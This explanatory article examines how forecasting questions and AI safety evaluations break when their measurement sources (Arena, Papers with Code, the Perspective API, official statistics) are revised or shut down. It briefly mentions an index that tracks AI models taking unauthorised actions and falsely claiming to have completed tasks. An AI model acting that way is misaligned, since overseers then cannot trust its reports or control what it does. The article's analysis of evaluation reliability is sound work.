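# When the measurement source disappears or changes under AI forecasts and evaluations

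## How forecasts and safety tests depend on outside measurements

Forecasters answer a forecasting question by giving a probability or a range of numbers for something nobody knows yet, such as whether a bill will pass by June or which company will lead a ranking of AI models at the end of the year. They want a score afterwards, so each question needs an answer they will all accept. Question writers attach resolution criteria, which are written rules for matching outcomes to answers. In these criteria, they usually name a resolution source, a publication, website or dataset that somebody else runs. A resolver then uses that source to decide the answer. The resolver may be a person, a panel, a vote or a program.

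AI developers do something similar when they test a model for safety. They run a set of tasks, score the results with a tool, and compare the score with a limit they set beforehand. The tasks or the tool often come from outside the company. Both forecasters and developers rely on a measurement whose maintainer has other users and no duty to leave it unchanged.

Forecasting platforms differ in who resolves a question. Metaculus collects probabilities instead of bets and combines them into a community forecast. Its administrators resolve all questions except some important ones, which it assigns to a named person or panel. On Polymarket, traders use cryptocurrency to buy and sell shares in outcomes, and a disputed result can go to a vote of people who hold a blockchain token. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, settles its own contracts under their published rules. Manifold uses play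 money, and the person who wrote a question normally resolves it.

People can disagree about how a forecasting question should resolve even when the facts are clear. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) described a market on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of that year. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether this counted as going "live", and the outcome went to a blockchain vote.

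### From the state of the world to a verdict

Polymarket runs a market on which company will have the top AI model on 31 December 2026. Following it from start to finish shows how many steps lie between the actual state of the world and the declared answer.

One AI model can be better than another at science and worse at programming, so whoever writes a forecasting question about the best model has to choose how to measure it. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses the text leaderboard of Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

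Arena ranks AI models by visitors' votes. As Arena's *How It Works* describes, a visitor types a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names are revealed and votes from the mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles chess ratings. Each model receives a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B:

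P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. Because the votes are only a sample of people's preferences, every rating has a confidence interval.

Arena also calculates ratings with "style control", which adjusts for the effect of an answer's length and formatting. When Arena introduced it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The December market uses the ranking without style control, but Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, which drew about $1 million and 1,747 traders, used the ranking with it.

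Next, the publisher influences the ranking. Arena decides which votes to count and how to display the results, and it also sells evaluations to AI labs, the kind of company whose models it ranks. Its display choices can affect which models are listed first. Arena used to report only the best rank that a model's confidence interval allowed, which let several models share first place and favoured new models with few votes. It now gives each model a unique rank by score and separately shows the range of plausible ranks.

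Copies of the figures can also disagree. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti, a user of the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, pointed out that a Gemini model in the top ten on Arena's website was missing from Arena's own dataset. A maintainer then updated the dataset by hand. The research group Epoch AI takes figures from one of Arena's coding leaderboards for its benchmark hub. It notes in *Text Arena (Coding)* that the leaderboard updates live, while the hub updates only periodically.

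Then somebody takes a reading at a stated time, in this case noon Eastern Time on 31 December, and the choice of date can change the answer. In the week to 6 September 2026, Anthropic held the top three places, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,505 ± 4. These intervals overlap, so the votes could not establish which model was really ahead, but the leading company was Anthropic either way. On 22 November, Google held the top three places, and Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 on a leaderboard of 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). It led the second-place model by 7 points, which by the formula above means that voters would prefer it to that model about 51% of the time.

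Finally, the resolver names a company, and the market pays whoever holds shares in that outcome. The name alone doesn't show the margin, the uncertainty interval or the choice of settings.

### Questions about the world and questions about a source

"Which company has the best model?" can have a different answer from "Which company will be first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 December?", because the second question is about what a source will show rather than about the world. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on Arena's default text ranking but first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis is a testing company, and its index combines results from tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Both rankings could be correct, because Arena measures which answers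 people like in everyday chat, while the index measures how well models do on set tasks.

Forecasters accept questions about a source mostly because the corresponding questions about the world would be impossible to score fairly. Two careful people can have good reasons to disagree about which model is best, whereas anybody can read a leaderboard. In a similar example from politics, Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers one about the country's score in a named annual report on freedom. The second question loses much of what made the first interesting, but forecasters know what they are predicting.

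A forecaster who wants to predict the leaderboard well must also predict the behaviour of its voters and its maintainer. On 12 May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison inserted into ordinary one-model chats. In its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added earlier votes of this kind, and recorded two new biases that it had corrected for, one of them in favour of the answer on the left. Scores could therefore move without any change in the models. An outside measurement is a good stand-in only while the gap between it and what it is meant to measure stays small, or at least constant.

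Metaculus separates questions about what a particular organisation will report from questions about the truth, for which a source is only an "acceptable approximation". Its example of the second kind is the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Question writers do not always make clear which kind they mean, and the distinction is easy to ignore until the source fails. Another count of deaths could then replace the missing one if the question was about deaths, but it could not show what the agency would have published.

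Scoring makes the dependence concrete. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives Google a 90% chance of leading on 31 December:

- If the resolver declares Google the leader, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If the resolver declares another company, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

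Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus Prediction, a weighted combination of forecasts that the platform has since discontinued, scored 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, and the simpler Community Prediction scored 0.108. The formula uses whatever outcome the resolver declared. If Google really led but the resolver declared a different leader because of a faulty reading, the forecaster above would score 0.81 despite making a good forecast. With nineteen other questions at 0.01 each, that error would raise the forecaster's average from 0.01 to 0.05.

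### The same dependence in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation begins with a particular harm. Suppose a developer fears that a chatbot will abuse its users. The developer writes or borrows a test, perhaps 10,000 provocative prompts, and sends them to the model. Reading 10,000 replies takes too long, so a scoring tool, usually another program, rates how abusive each reply is from 0 to 1. Replies above 0.5 count as failures. The developer releases the model only if it fails on at most 1% of the prompts.

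Suppose 80 of 10,000 replies fail, a rate of 0.8%, and the developer releases the model. If the maintainer of the scoring tool had retrained it a week earlier so that borderline replies scored a little higher, the same replies might have produced 130 failures, or 1.3%, and the developer would have held the model back. If the retraining had instead lowered the scores, a model that should have failed could have passed, and the developer could not have detected this from the result.

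Maintainers of scoring tools do sometimes change how they calculate scores. Arena runs a separate leaderboard for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and one of its scores concerns mistakes on the command line. Until October 2026, fixed rules determined whether a command had failed, and the score measured how many turns the model took to recover. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit. On 12 October, Arena began using a language model to identify failures and started scoring failures per command. Arena announced and explained the change, which not every maintainer does, and reported that many models' scores had shifted. On 8 October, it had also launched an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of having completed a task. If a developer tied a release rule to a score like that, every later change in how Arena calculates the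 score would also affect the rule.

An unusable measurement is harder to handle in safety testing than in forecasting, for two reasons. A forecasting platform can annul a question, closing it without a score when one of its key assumptions fails, but a developer with an unusable test result still has to decide whether to release the model or wait. The developer also often judges its own results. It may choose the test, set the threshold and interpret the result despite having a commercial interest in the outcome, whereas a trader on Polymarket at least has opponents who will object to a self-serving interpretation.

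### Five ways the measurement fails

The links described above can fail separately or together. Most cases fall under one of five headings:

- The source stops. On 10 March 2026 Arena discontinued the "Author Vote" category of its video leaderboards, so that series has no later readings.
- The maintainer revises it. The highest score on the Intelligence Index was 66 on 1 September 2026, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, but after a change of tests the leader on 27 October had 58.
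- It runs out of range. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the science test GPQA Diamond from its index because of saturation, the state in which the best models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart.
- Somebody games it. A voter on Arena can ask an anonymous model for its name and then vote for a favourite company, which is why Arena filters out conversations of this kind.
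- Outsiders cannot check it. In version 5 of the index, 60% of the weight rests on private test sets or held-out answers, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

A dead link is obvious, but a revision may look like news about AI. A reader who saw a top score of 66 in September and 58 in October, without the version number, could conclude that the best models had become worse. The day after version 5 appeared, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google in first place with 59. That one-point rise came from a new model, while the eight-point drop before it came from new tests.

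Fixing one problem with a test can also create another. Artificial Analysis moved towards private test sets to prevent gaming, since developers cannot train models on questions they have never seen. But forecasters and regulators cannot rerun a private test when a score looks wrong. Replacing a saturated test makes it possible to tell strong models apart again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, which is a problem for anyone whose forecasting question or threshold refers to the old scale.

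## Trackers, datasets and statistics that stop being published

A source that closes publishes no new data, and its old data survives only if someone copied it. The best-documented case in AI is Papers with Code, a website that collected test results from machine-learning papers until it went offline in July 2025.

### What Papers with Code recorded

Machine-learning researchers usually report how a new method scores on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Without a shared record of these scores, finding the best one so far would mean searching thousands of papers. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in July 2018 to provide that record, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). The site had a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric, for example image classification, the ImageNet photographs and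 the percentage of correct labels. It linked the results to papers and code. Outsiders as well as a paper's authors could submit results, as López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) note in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*.

Within a year the site covered more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Facebook AI, now part of Meta, acquired it in December 2019 and promised to keep it a "neutral, open and free resource". Codesota counts 9,327 leaderboards and 5,628 datasets on the site by the time it closed. Codesota is building a replacement, so it has a reason to stress the loss. Its count of 79,817 links between papers and code is also hard to reconcile with the surviving file of such links, which has about 300,000 rows.

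Question writers liked the site because one free page showed the current record for a benchmark. Around 2023, for instance, some drafted questions about MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and linked to the site's MMLU leaderboard. One question was how long an open-source model would take to match GPT-4's score, and another was when Google would release a model that beat that score.

### The closure and what survived it

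On 24 and 25 July 2025, visitors to Papers with Code began to see server errors and garbled text. By 26 July the site's address redirected to the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, as the forum user cqsyf reported in *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*. Search and leaderboards were gone, and users had received no notice.

Meta left little first-hand record of the decision. ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* preserves the closest thing to one, a list of requests from the project's GitHub page. One user asked the maintainers to bring the website back, and another asked them to say in the project description whether it was in "SUNSET". Both requests were still open months later.

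The address now leads to Trending Papers, a page on Hugging Face's website. Accounts differ on the timing. According to Codesota, the redirect was in place within days, but the German science library TIB wrote in a blog post, reproduced on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page, that Hugging Face announced a successor about a month after the site disappeared. Trending Papers shows which papers are popular, so it could not resolve a question about the best score on a benchmark.

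Copies of the Papers with Code data outlasted the website. While the site was running, it offered its contents as downloadable files, including the evaluation tables behind the leaderboards, and regenerated them daily. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds copies of these files from the end of July 2025. The TIB had also imported benchmark data into its own public database in 2021.

Anyone can still download the final benchmark tables, so López-Moreno and colleagues are too pessimistic in listing historical benchmark tables among the things lost. They are right about the tables' history, though, because the site replaced its files every day and a single copy cannot show when somebody added or corrected an entry. A resolver could therefore use the archive to find the record at the end of July 2025, and could estimate an earlier record from the papers' dates, but could not be sure what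 the leaderboard displayed on a given day in 2023. The archive is no help for dates after the closure because, as Coursera's *papers with code* explains, it contains no results added to the field since then.

### Why the revived site is a new series

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a new Papers with Code at an address one letter shorter than the old one. A week later, Rogge reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) that the site had about 3,000 evaluations and that more were being added gradually, starting with models that Hugging Face's software library supports. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and at launch Rogge was checking the results personally.

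The name is the same, but a record depends on which results the maintainer has collected. If C(t) is the collection on date t, the leaderboard shows

record(t) = the highest score among the results in C(t)

A leaderboard's top score can't fall as long as its maintainer only adds correct results. The new site began with a different and much smaller collection, so its top score for a benchmark can be lower than the old site's was in 2025. Suppose the old leaderboard had a top score of 91.2%, from a paper whose model never reached Hugging Face's library, and the new one starts at 90.5%. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a decline that can't have happened. If the new site started higher instead, the gap would be harder to spot because it would look like ordinary progress.

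A tracker's contents can also depend on how it collects results. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, November 2026) described a similar automatic tracker for methods that learn from networks of connected data, which held 27,723 results from 885 papers. Ritzert compared how six language models extracted one table of 26 results. Every number they copied was correct, but three of the models skipped nine results that could easily be mistaken for minor variants. The omissions did not change the table's top score, but they would have if one of the skipped results had ranked first.

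Ritzert also warns that an automatic tracker can merge results from incompatible test procedures, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable. The same warning applies to the old Papers with Code, which took in scores from many papers and extracted some of them automatically. Two trackers that list the same benchmark may therefore contain different errors.

None of this makes the new site worse than the old one. But Ritzert already calls it the best-known leaderboard site in machine learning, and a resolver with an old question that says "according to Papers with Code" could easily open the new site and take the first number on the page. The resolver should first check whether the new site reproduces the old records for July 2025. If it doesn't, the numbers from the two sites belong to different series.

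### What happened to the questions

The closure did less damage than it might have because, for both MMLU questions, the events happened while the old site was still up and the companies published the scores themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1, an openly downloadable model from July 2024, scored 87.3% with five worked examples in the prompt, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The result for Google's Gemini Ultra is less clear. Google announced a score of 90.0% in December 2023, based on sampling 32 answers to each question, but the model scored 83.7% with five examples, the setting used for GPT-4's 86.4%. A resolver would have had to choose between these setups even with a working leaderboard.

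Far more questions of this type came from a tournament on AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It had 111 questions, some with horizons of more than six years, and one of its four categories covered the best performance on various benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) counted 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The closure came two years later, too late to affect those questions, but the other 42 could still be affected by changes to their sources.

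Losing these sources would affect some kinds of forecast more than others. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. If a leaderboard's closure removed mainly benchmark questions, the remaining questions would make forecasters look more optimistic about AI than they had been.

Resolvers can also increase the risk by being slow, because the source may disappear before they check it. In 2021 the writer of many overdue AI questions on Metaculus planned to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later.

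### A contest that ended: the Loebner Prize

Sometimes the missing source is an event, such as the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the computer program that could best pass as human in conversation. The American inventor Hugh Loebner founded it in 1991. Judges usually exchanged typed messages with a program and a person and tried to tell them apart. The contest offered a silver medal for the first program that judges could not distinguish from a person by text alone. No program won the medal, and the last contest took place in 2019.

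A few months later, Metaculus opened a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system would become publicly known. The criteria require one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a hard test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
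- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The question still made sense after the prize ended, because its criteria specify a type of test and do not require anyone to win the medal. Forecasters kept predicting it for years. But there is no longer a jury whose medal would settle the first condition, so a resolver has to decide which other experiments are similar enough.

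In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when they chatted with it and a real person for five minutes. This is strong evidence that a model can pass some Turing tests. But the judges were students and paid online participants, and a longer conversation with experts might have gone differently. Two resolvers could accept the experiment's results and still disagree about whether it was the right type of Turing test.

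### A dataset taken down, a leaderboard retired

The MATH dataset consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of which serve as the test. In January 2025 Hugging Face disabled its main copy after a copyright notice from Art of Problem Solving, a company whose website hosts many of the problems and solutions. The published scores stayed valid and other copies remained in circulation, but researchers no longer had an agreed place to get the test from.

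Many already used a 500-problem subset instead. Whether that is good enough depends on the question. In a contest that the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt set up in 2021, forecasters expected the best model to score about 52% by June 2025, five months after the takedown. OpenAI researchers had reported 78% on the subset as early as 2023. The sampling error for n problems and a true success rate p is roughly

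√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. An error of that size could not bring 78% anywhere near 52%, so the forecasters had clearly been too cautious whichever version one uses. For a question about which of two models is ahead by one point, the same subset would be too small.

In March 2025 Hugging Face also retired its Open LLM Leaderboard, which had tested more than 13,000 openly available language models over about two years. The maintainers said that the tests were becoming obsolete and that the ranking could encourage developers to improve their models in directions that no longer mattered. They left the results available.

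A reader of those results still has to know how the maintainers calculated them. The second version of the leaderboard, from June 2024, rescaled each score so that random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

The series used a scale on which guessing earned 0 points and a perfect result earned 100. Guessing gives 25% on a test with four options per question, so a model with 40% correct answers received 20 points. Anyone who continued the series with raw percentages from company announcements would see a 20-point improvement for a model that had not changed.

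A retired leaderboard can also look like a working one. In April 2026, more than a year after the Open LLM Leaderboard was retired, Codesota still recommended it for looking up language models. The page loads and shows a model in first place, but that model is only the best of those tested before March 2025.

### Late statistics and missing ones

Official statistics can also be interrupted, although they seem safer than websites because government agencies have a legal duty and a budget to produce them. When funding lapsed in 2025, the US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the country's figures on jobs and prices, stopped almost all of its work.

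The bureau had already collected September's employment data. It published them on 20 November, seven weeks late, with an unemployment rate of 4.4%. Forecasting questions about September could still be resolved from these data, unless their criteria set an earlier deadline.

October 2025 has an official jobs figure but no official unemployment rate, because the bureau collects the two differently. The number of jobs comes from employers, who keep payroll records and could still report October's numbers afterwards, so the bureau published them with November's on 16 December. The unemployment rate comes from interviews with about 60,000 households, who say whether they worked or looked for work during a particular period. Nobody held these interviews in October. The bureau decided not to collect the answers later, because people asked in December would have had to remember which week they had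 applied for a job. The missing rate is the first gap in a monthly series that goes back to 1948.

The November rate was 4.6%, and the midpoint between September and November is 4.5%. If a question had asked whether the October rate would be 4.5% or higher, resolving it with that midpoint would make the answer depend entirely on the assumption that unemployment rose in a straight line. How unemployment would move is the sort of thing the forecasters were trying to predict.

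The bureau also published no overall consumer price index for October, because nobody had visited the shops to record prices. This created a problem for holders of the US Treasury's inflation-protected bonds, whose value follows the index. The Treasury had a fallback clause, a rule written in advance for the case where the source is missing. It takes the last available index and extends it by one month at the average rate of the previous twelve:

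October substitute = September 2025 × (September 2025 / September 2024)^(1/12)

= 324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) ≈ 325.604

The formula works well for bonds because both sides know the payment and neither can argue for a more convenient number. But it would be a poor way to score forecasts of October inflation. It uses only data up to September, so it gives a rise of about 0.25% whatever prices did in October. A forecaster who correctly predicted a jump in prices would score worse than one who read the clause and calculated the formula's result.

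The gap also affected later figures. To calculate the November index, the bureau carried some old rents forward, in effect assuming that they had not risen in October. This lowered the reported annual inflation rate. A question about November therefore had a published answer, but one of lower quality than forecasters had expected.

### Warning, archives and substitutes

| What stopped | Warning to users | What remained | Closest substitute |
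|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code | None | Data files from July 2025 and an import from 2021 | Revived site with a different collection |
| Loebner Prize | Little; no contest followed 2019 | Results of past contests | Turing tests with other judges and rules |
| Main copy of MATH | None | Published scores and other copies | The same problems, or 500 of them |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Announcement with reasons | All results up to March 2025 | Other tests, often on a different scale |
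| October 2025 job numbers | Shutdown widely expected | Employers' records | The same figure, published late |
| October 2025 unemployment rate | Shutdown widely expected | No interviews | Estimates from neighbouring months |

Advance warning made less difference than one might expect. Papers with Code disappeared without warning, but most of its final data survived because the maintainers had been publishing copies all along. Although the government shutdown was in the news for weeks beforehand, the October unemployment rate was still lost because the survey interviews were never held, so users had no data to archive.

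Whether a resolver should wait, use an archive or look for a substitute depends on whether the missing number was ever recorded or published. If it was recorded but not published, waiting is the best choice. If the source had already published it, an archived copy is enough. If nobody ever made the measurement, the resolver can only estimate it, and forecasters should know that their score will partly depend on how it was estimated.

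## A safety-scoring tool retrained without notice and then closed: the Perspective API

The Perspective API is a free online service that rates how abusive a piece of text is. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate readers' comments, and will close it on 31 December 2026. Researchers made it the standard tool for measuring abusive output from language models, even though Jigsaw retrained it without telling them which version they were using.

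A program sends the service a short text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as insult, profanity and threat. The main attribute is toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if its toxicity score is above 0.5.

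Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one with 0.4. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, far more than in any ordinary discussion. The service also ignored everything after the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation.

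### From comment moderation to model testing

Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the team had built the tool for conversations between people, and that developers of generative models took it up later. It suited them because it was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and came from a company they trusted. Once the best-known tests used it, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too.

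One of those tests is RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from 2020 with about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each cut into a prompt and a continuation. A tester gives a model the prompts, collects 25 new continuations for each and sends them to Perspective. A common summary is the expected maximum toxicity, which takes the worst continuation for each prompt and averages over all N prompts:

EMT = (1/N) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ,₁, …, sᵢ,₂₅)

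where sᵢ,ⱼ is the toxicity score of continuation j for prompt i. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models on many tasks, uses 1,000 of the prompts with five continuations each. Its main figure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that count as toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for comparing the accuracy of other detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion in social science, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 are critiques. In the 140 papers that use Perspective for evaluation, measurement or filtering, its scores and their errors feed directly into the research or the training data.

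### The same texts, scored again

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested how much the tool had changed by using it to rescore the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. The published scores dated from before September 2020, and the new ones from February 2023.

About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% reduction, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the drop is actually 46%. The dataset's builders had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Under the new scores, the top quarter contained 5,228 sentences and the bottom quarter contained 48,600.

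Some of the old scores were plainly wrong, and the newer version corrected them. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the beginning of a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a sentence with an obscenity that the old version had missed rose from 0.11 to 0.89. These were among the largest changes, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the 10,000 were corrections.

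The improvement still made comparisons between models unreliable. HELM had scored each model's output around the time it added the model, and did not rescore it when Perspective changed. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models but 24 changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' scores had changed. The toxic fraction for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, which moved it from 35th to 23rd place, while text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 and dropped from 31st to 34th.

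Scores in the lower half of the ranking were so close together that a change of 0.017 was enough to move a model twelve places. The least toxic models barely moved. Many of these came from Cohere, where the researchers worked, but others can check the result using the researchers' published data and code. HELM was less than six months old at the time.

### How a newer model can look safer

GPT-3's published expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75. When the researchers rescored the same output, it was 0.62, as Pozzobon (2023) reports in a summary of the study. Suppose a company had tested a new model at that point and obtained 0.65. Next to the published 0.75, this looks like a clear improvement. The difference has two parts:

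new model now − GPT-3 then = (new model now − GPT-3 now) + (GPT-3 now − GPT-3 then)

0.65 − 0.75 = (0.65 − 0.62) + (0.62 − 0.75)

−0.10 = +0.03 − 0.13

The new model is slightly more toxic than GPT-3 when the same version of the tool scores both, so the apparent gain comes entirely from the second bracket, the change in the tool. A reader with only the two published numbers cannot calculate the brackets separately. Doing so requires GPT-3's original output and a new score for it from the version of the tool used on the new model.

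Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Testers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many sorted the prompts by their 2020 scores but scored the new continuations themselves. Their "toxic" group therefore still contained the football club and thousands of other prompts that the current version rated harmless. These prompts probably provoke less abuse, which would lower the group's average toxicity. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' measured toxicity went up, especially on toxic prompts.

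The problem also affected research on making models less toxic. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had been published only months earlier with an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring the same output gave 23.6%. Its developers had taken the figures for rival methods from a 2021 paper. When every method was rescored, UDDIA did worse relative to its rivals than the published figures suggested. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

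### Why Jigsaw had to retrain it

A tool that detects abuse needs updating because people invent new insults and find ways around filters. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, a Jigsaw and Google paper on the tool's next model, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) noted that online communities develop their own lingo over time. Hartmann and colleagues, otherwise severe critics, accept that new slurs and coded language justified updates.

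A frozen measuring tool can become less accurate even if its scores remain comparable. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which an unchanged scoring model agrees less and less with human evaluators because the cases it receives have changed. A version of Perspective frozen in 2017 might have shown toxicity falling in every model only because it missed newer forms of abuse.

This is a good argument for retraining but a poor one for updating without a version number or notice. Jigsaw had an announcement group but warned that it could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice. Users also could not request an earlier version. Keeping old models online costs money, a fair objection for a free service, but adding a version number to each reply costs almost nothing. The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models,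 raise a task's version number whenever a change makes new scores incomparable with old ones, and they record what they changed.

Users of an unversioned tool can at least detect a change. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that the maintainers of a benchmark like HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores differ from last time, the maintainers should rescore every model's output, and mark or remove any model whose output is no longer available.

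### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Some developers, including Google and DeepMind, have reported also using Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. If the same tool later grades the finished model, the tool's mistakes can go unnoticed at both stages.

Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. If a developer removed everything scoring above 0.5 from the training data, the English insult would be removed but the Hindi one would remain, and the model could learn it. If the model later used the word, Perspective would again score it at 0.10, so the model would pass the evaluation.

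The opposite mistake, scoring harmless text as toxic, is just as hard to see. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A filter with this fault removes harmless text about gay people from the training data, so the model learns less about them. A toxicity test will not reveal this gap, because it measures only abuse in what the model writes.

Some researchers used Perspective's scores to label a model's training examples and then used Perspective to evaluate the model, which made the evaluation completely circular. A good score shows that the model agrees with Perspective, which is weaker evidence that people would agree with the model. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity using published cases and did not measure how large the effect is. A developer could reduce the risk by grading the model with human raters or with a tool built from different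 data.

### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, which have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and to Jigsaw's wish to work on other problems. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. Users got more warning than those of Papers with Code, but it helps only with what they can score before the end of the year. Software that depends on Perspective also needs changes, including garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses and has detectors that call the API.

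Hartmann and colleagues used the remaining time to build an archive. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they sent Perspective about 6.2 million records from 77 datasets and obtained scores for 5,897,618 of them. Most of the records that failed were in languages the tool doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive contains six attribute scores, an identifier and the time of the query. It doesn't include the texts, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

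Researchers can still use the archive to check how Perspective scored a known text in 2026. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so they can compare that dataset's scores from 2020 and 2026. They can also run a replacement tool on the archived texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective.

The archive cannot be used to score a new model. Given the old prompts, a model released in 2027 will write continuations that are not in the archive, and nobody will be able to obtain Perspective scores for them. A replacement tool could only estimate the scores Perspective would have given. The archive also cannot restore the versions of Perspective from before 2026. The archived scores may come from more than one version, and the service doesn't report which version produced them. If Jigsaw retrained the model in July, the archive contains scores from before and after the change.

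### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind each result, with a citable version |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that consider who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
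| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far human raters agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no single vendor controls, separate from what it grades |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and rating instructions open to audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity worked out with affected communities, including their disagreements |
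| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that none can end the service by leaving |

Reproducibility would have prevented the unannounced updates, and independence and sustainability would have made the closure less damaging. But even with perfect versioning, Perspective could still have measured the wrong thing, because rudeness and incivility are different. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score for detecting political incivility was 0.33, where 1 means it finds every case without a false alarm.

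The requirements also conflict with privacy. A tool needs information about the speaker and the target to judge a remark in context. A full audit needs information about the people who rated the training examples. Funding is another obstacle, and Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost.

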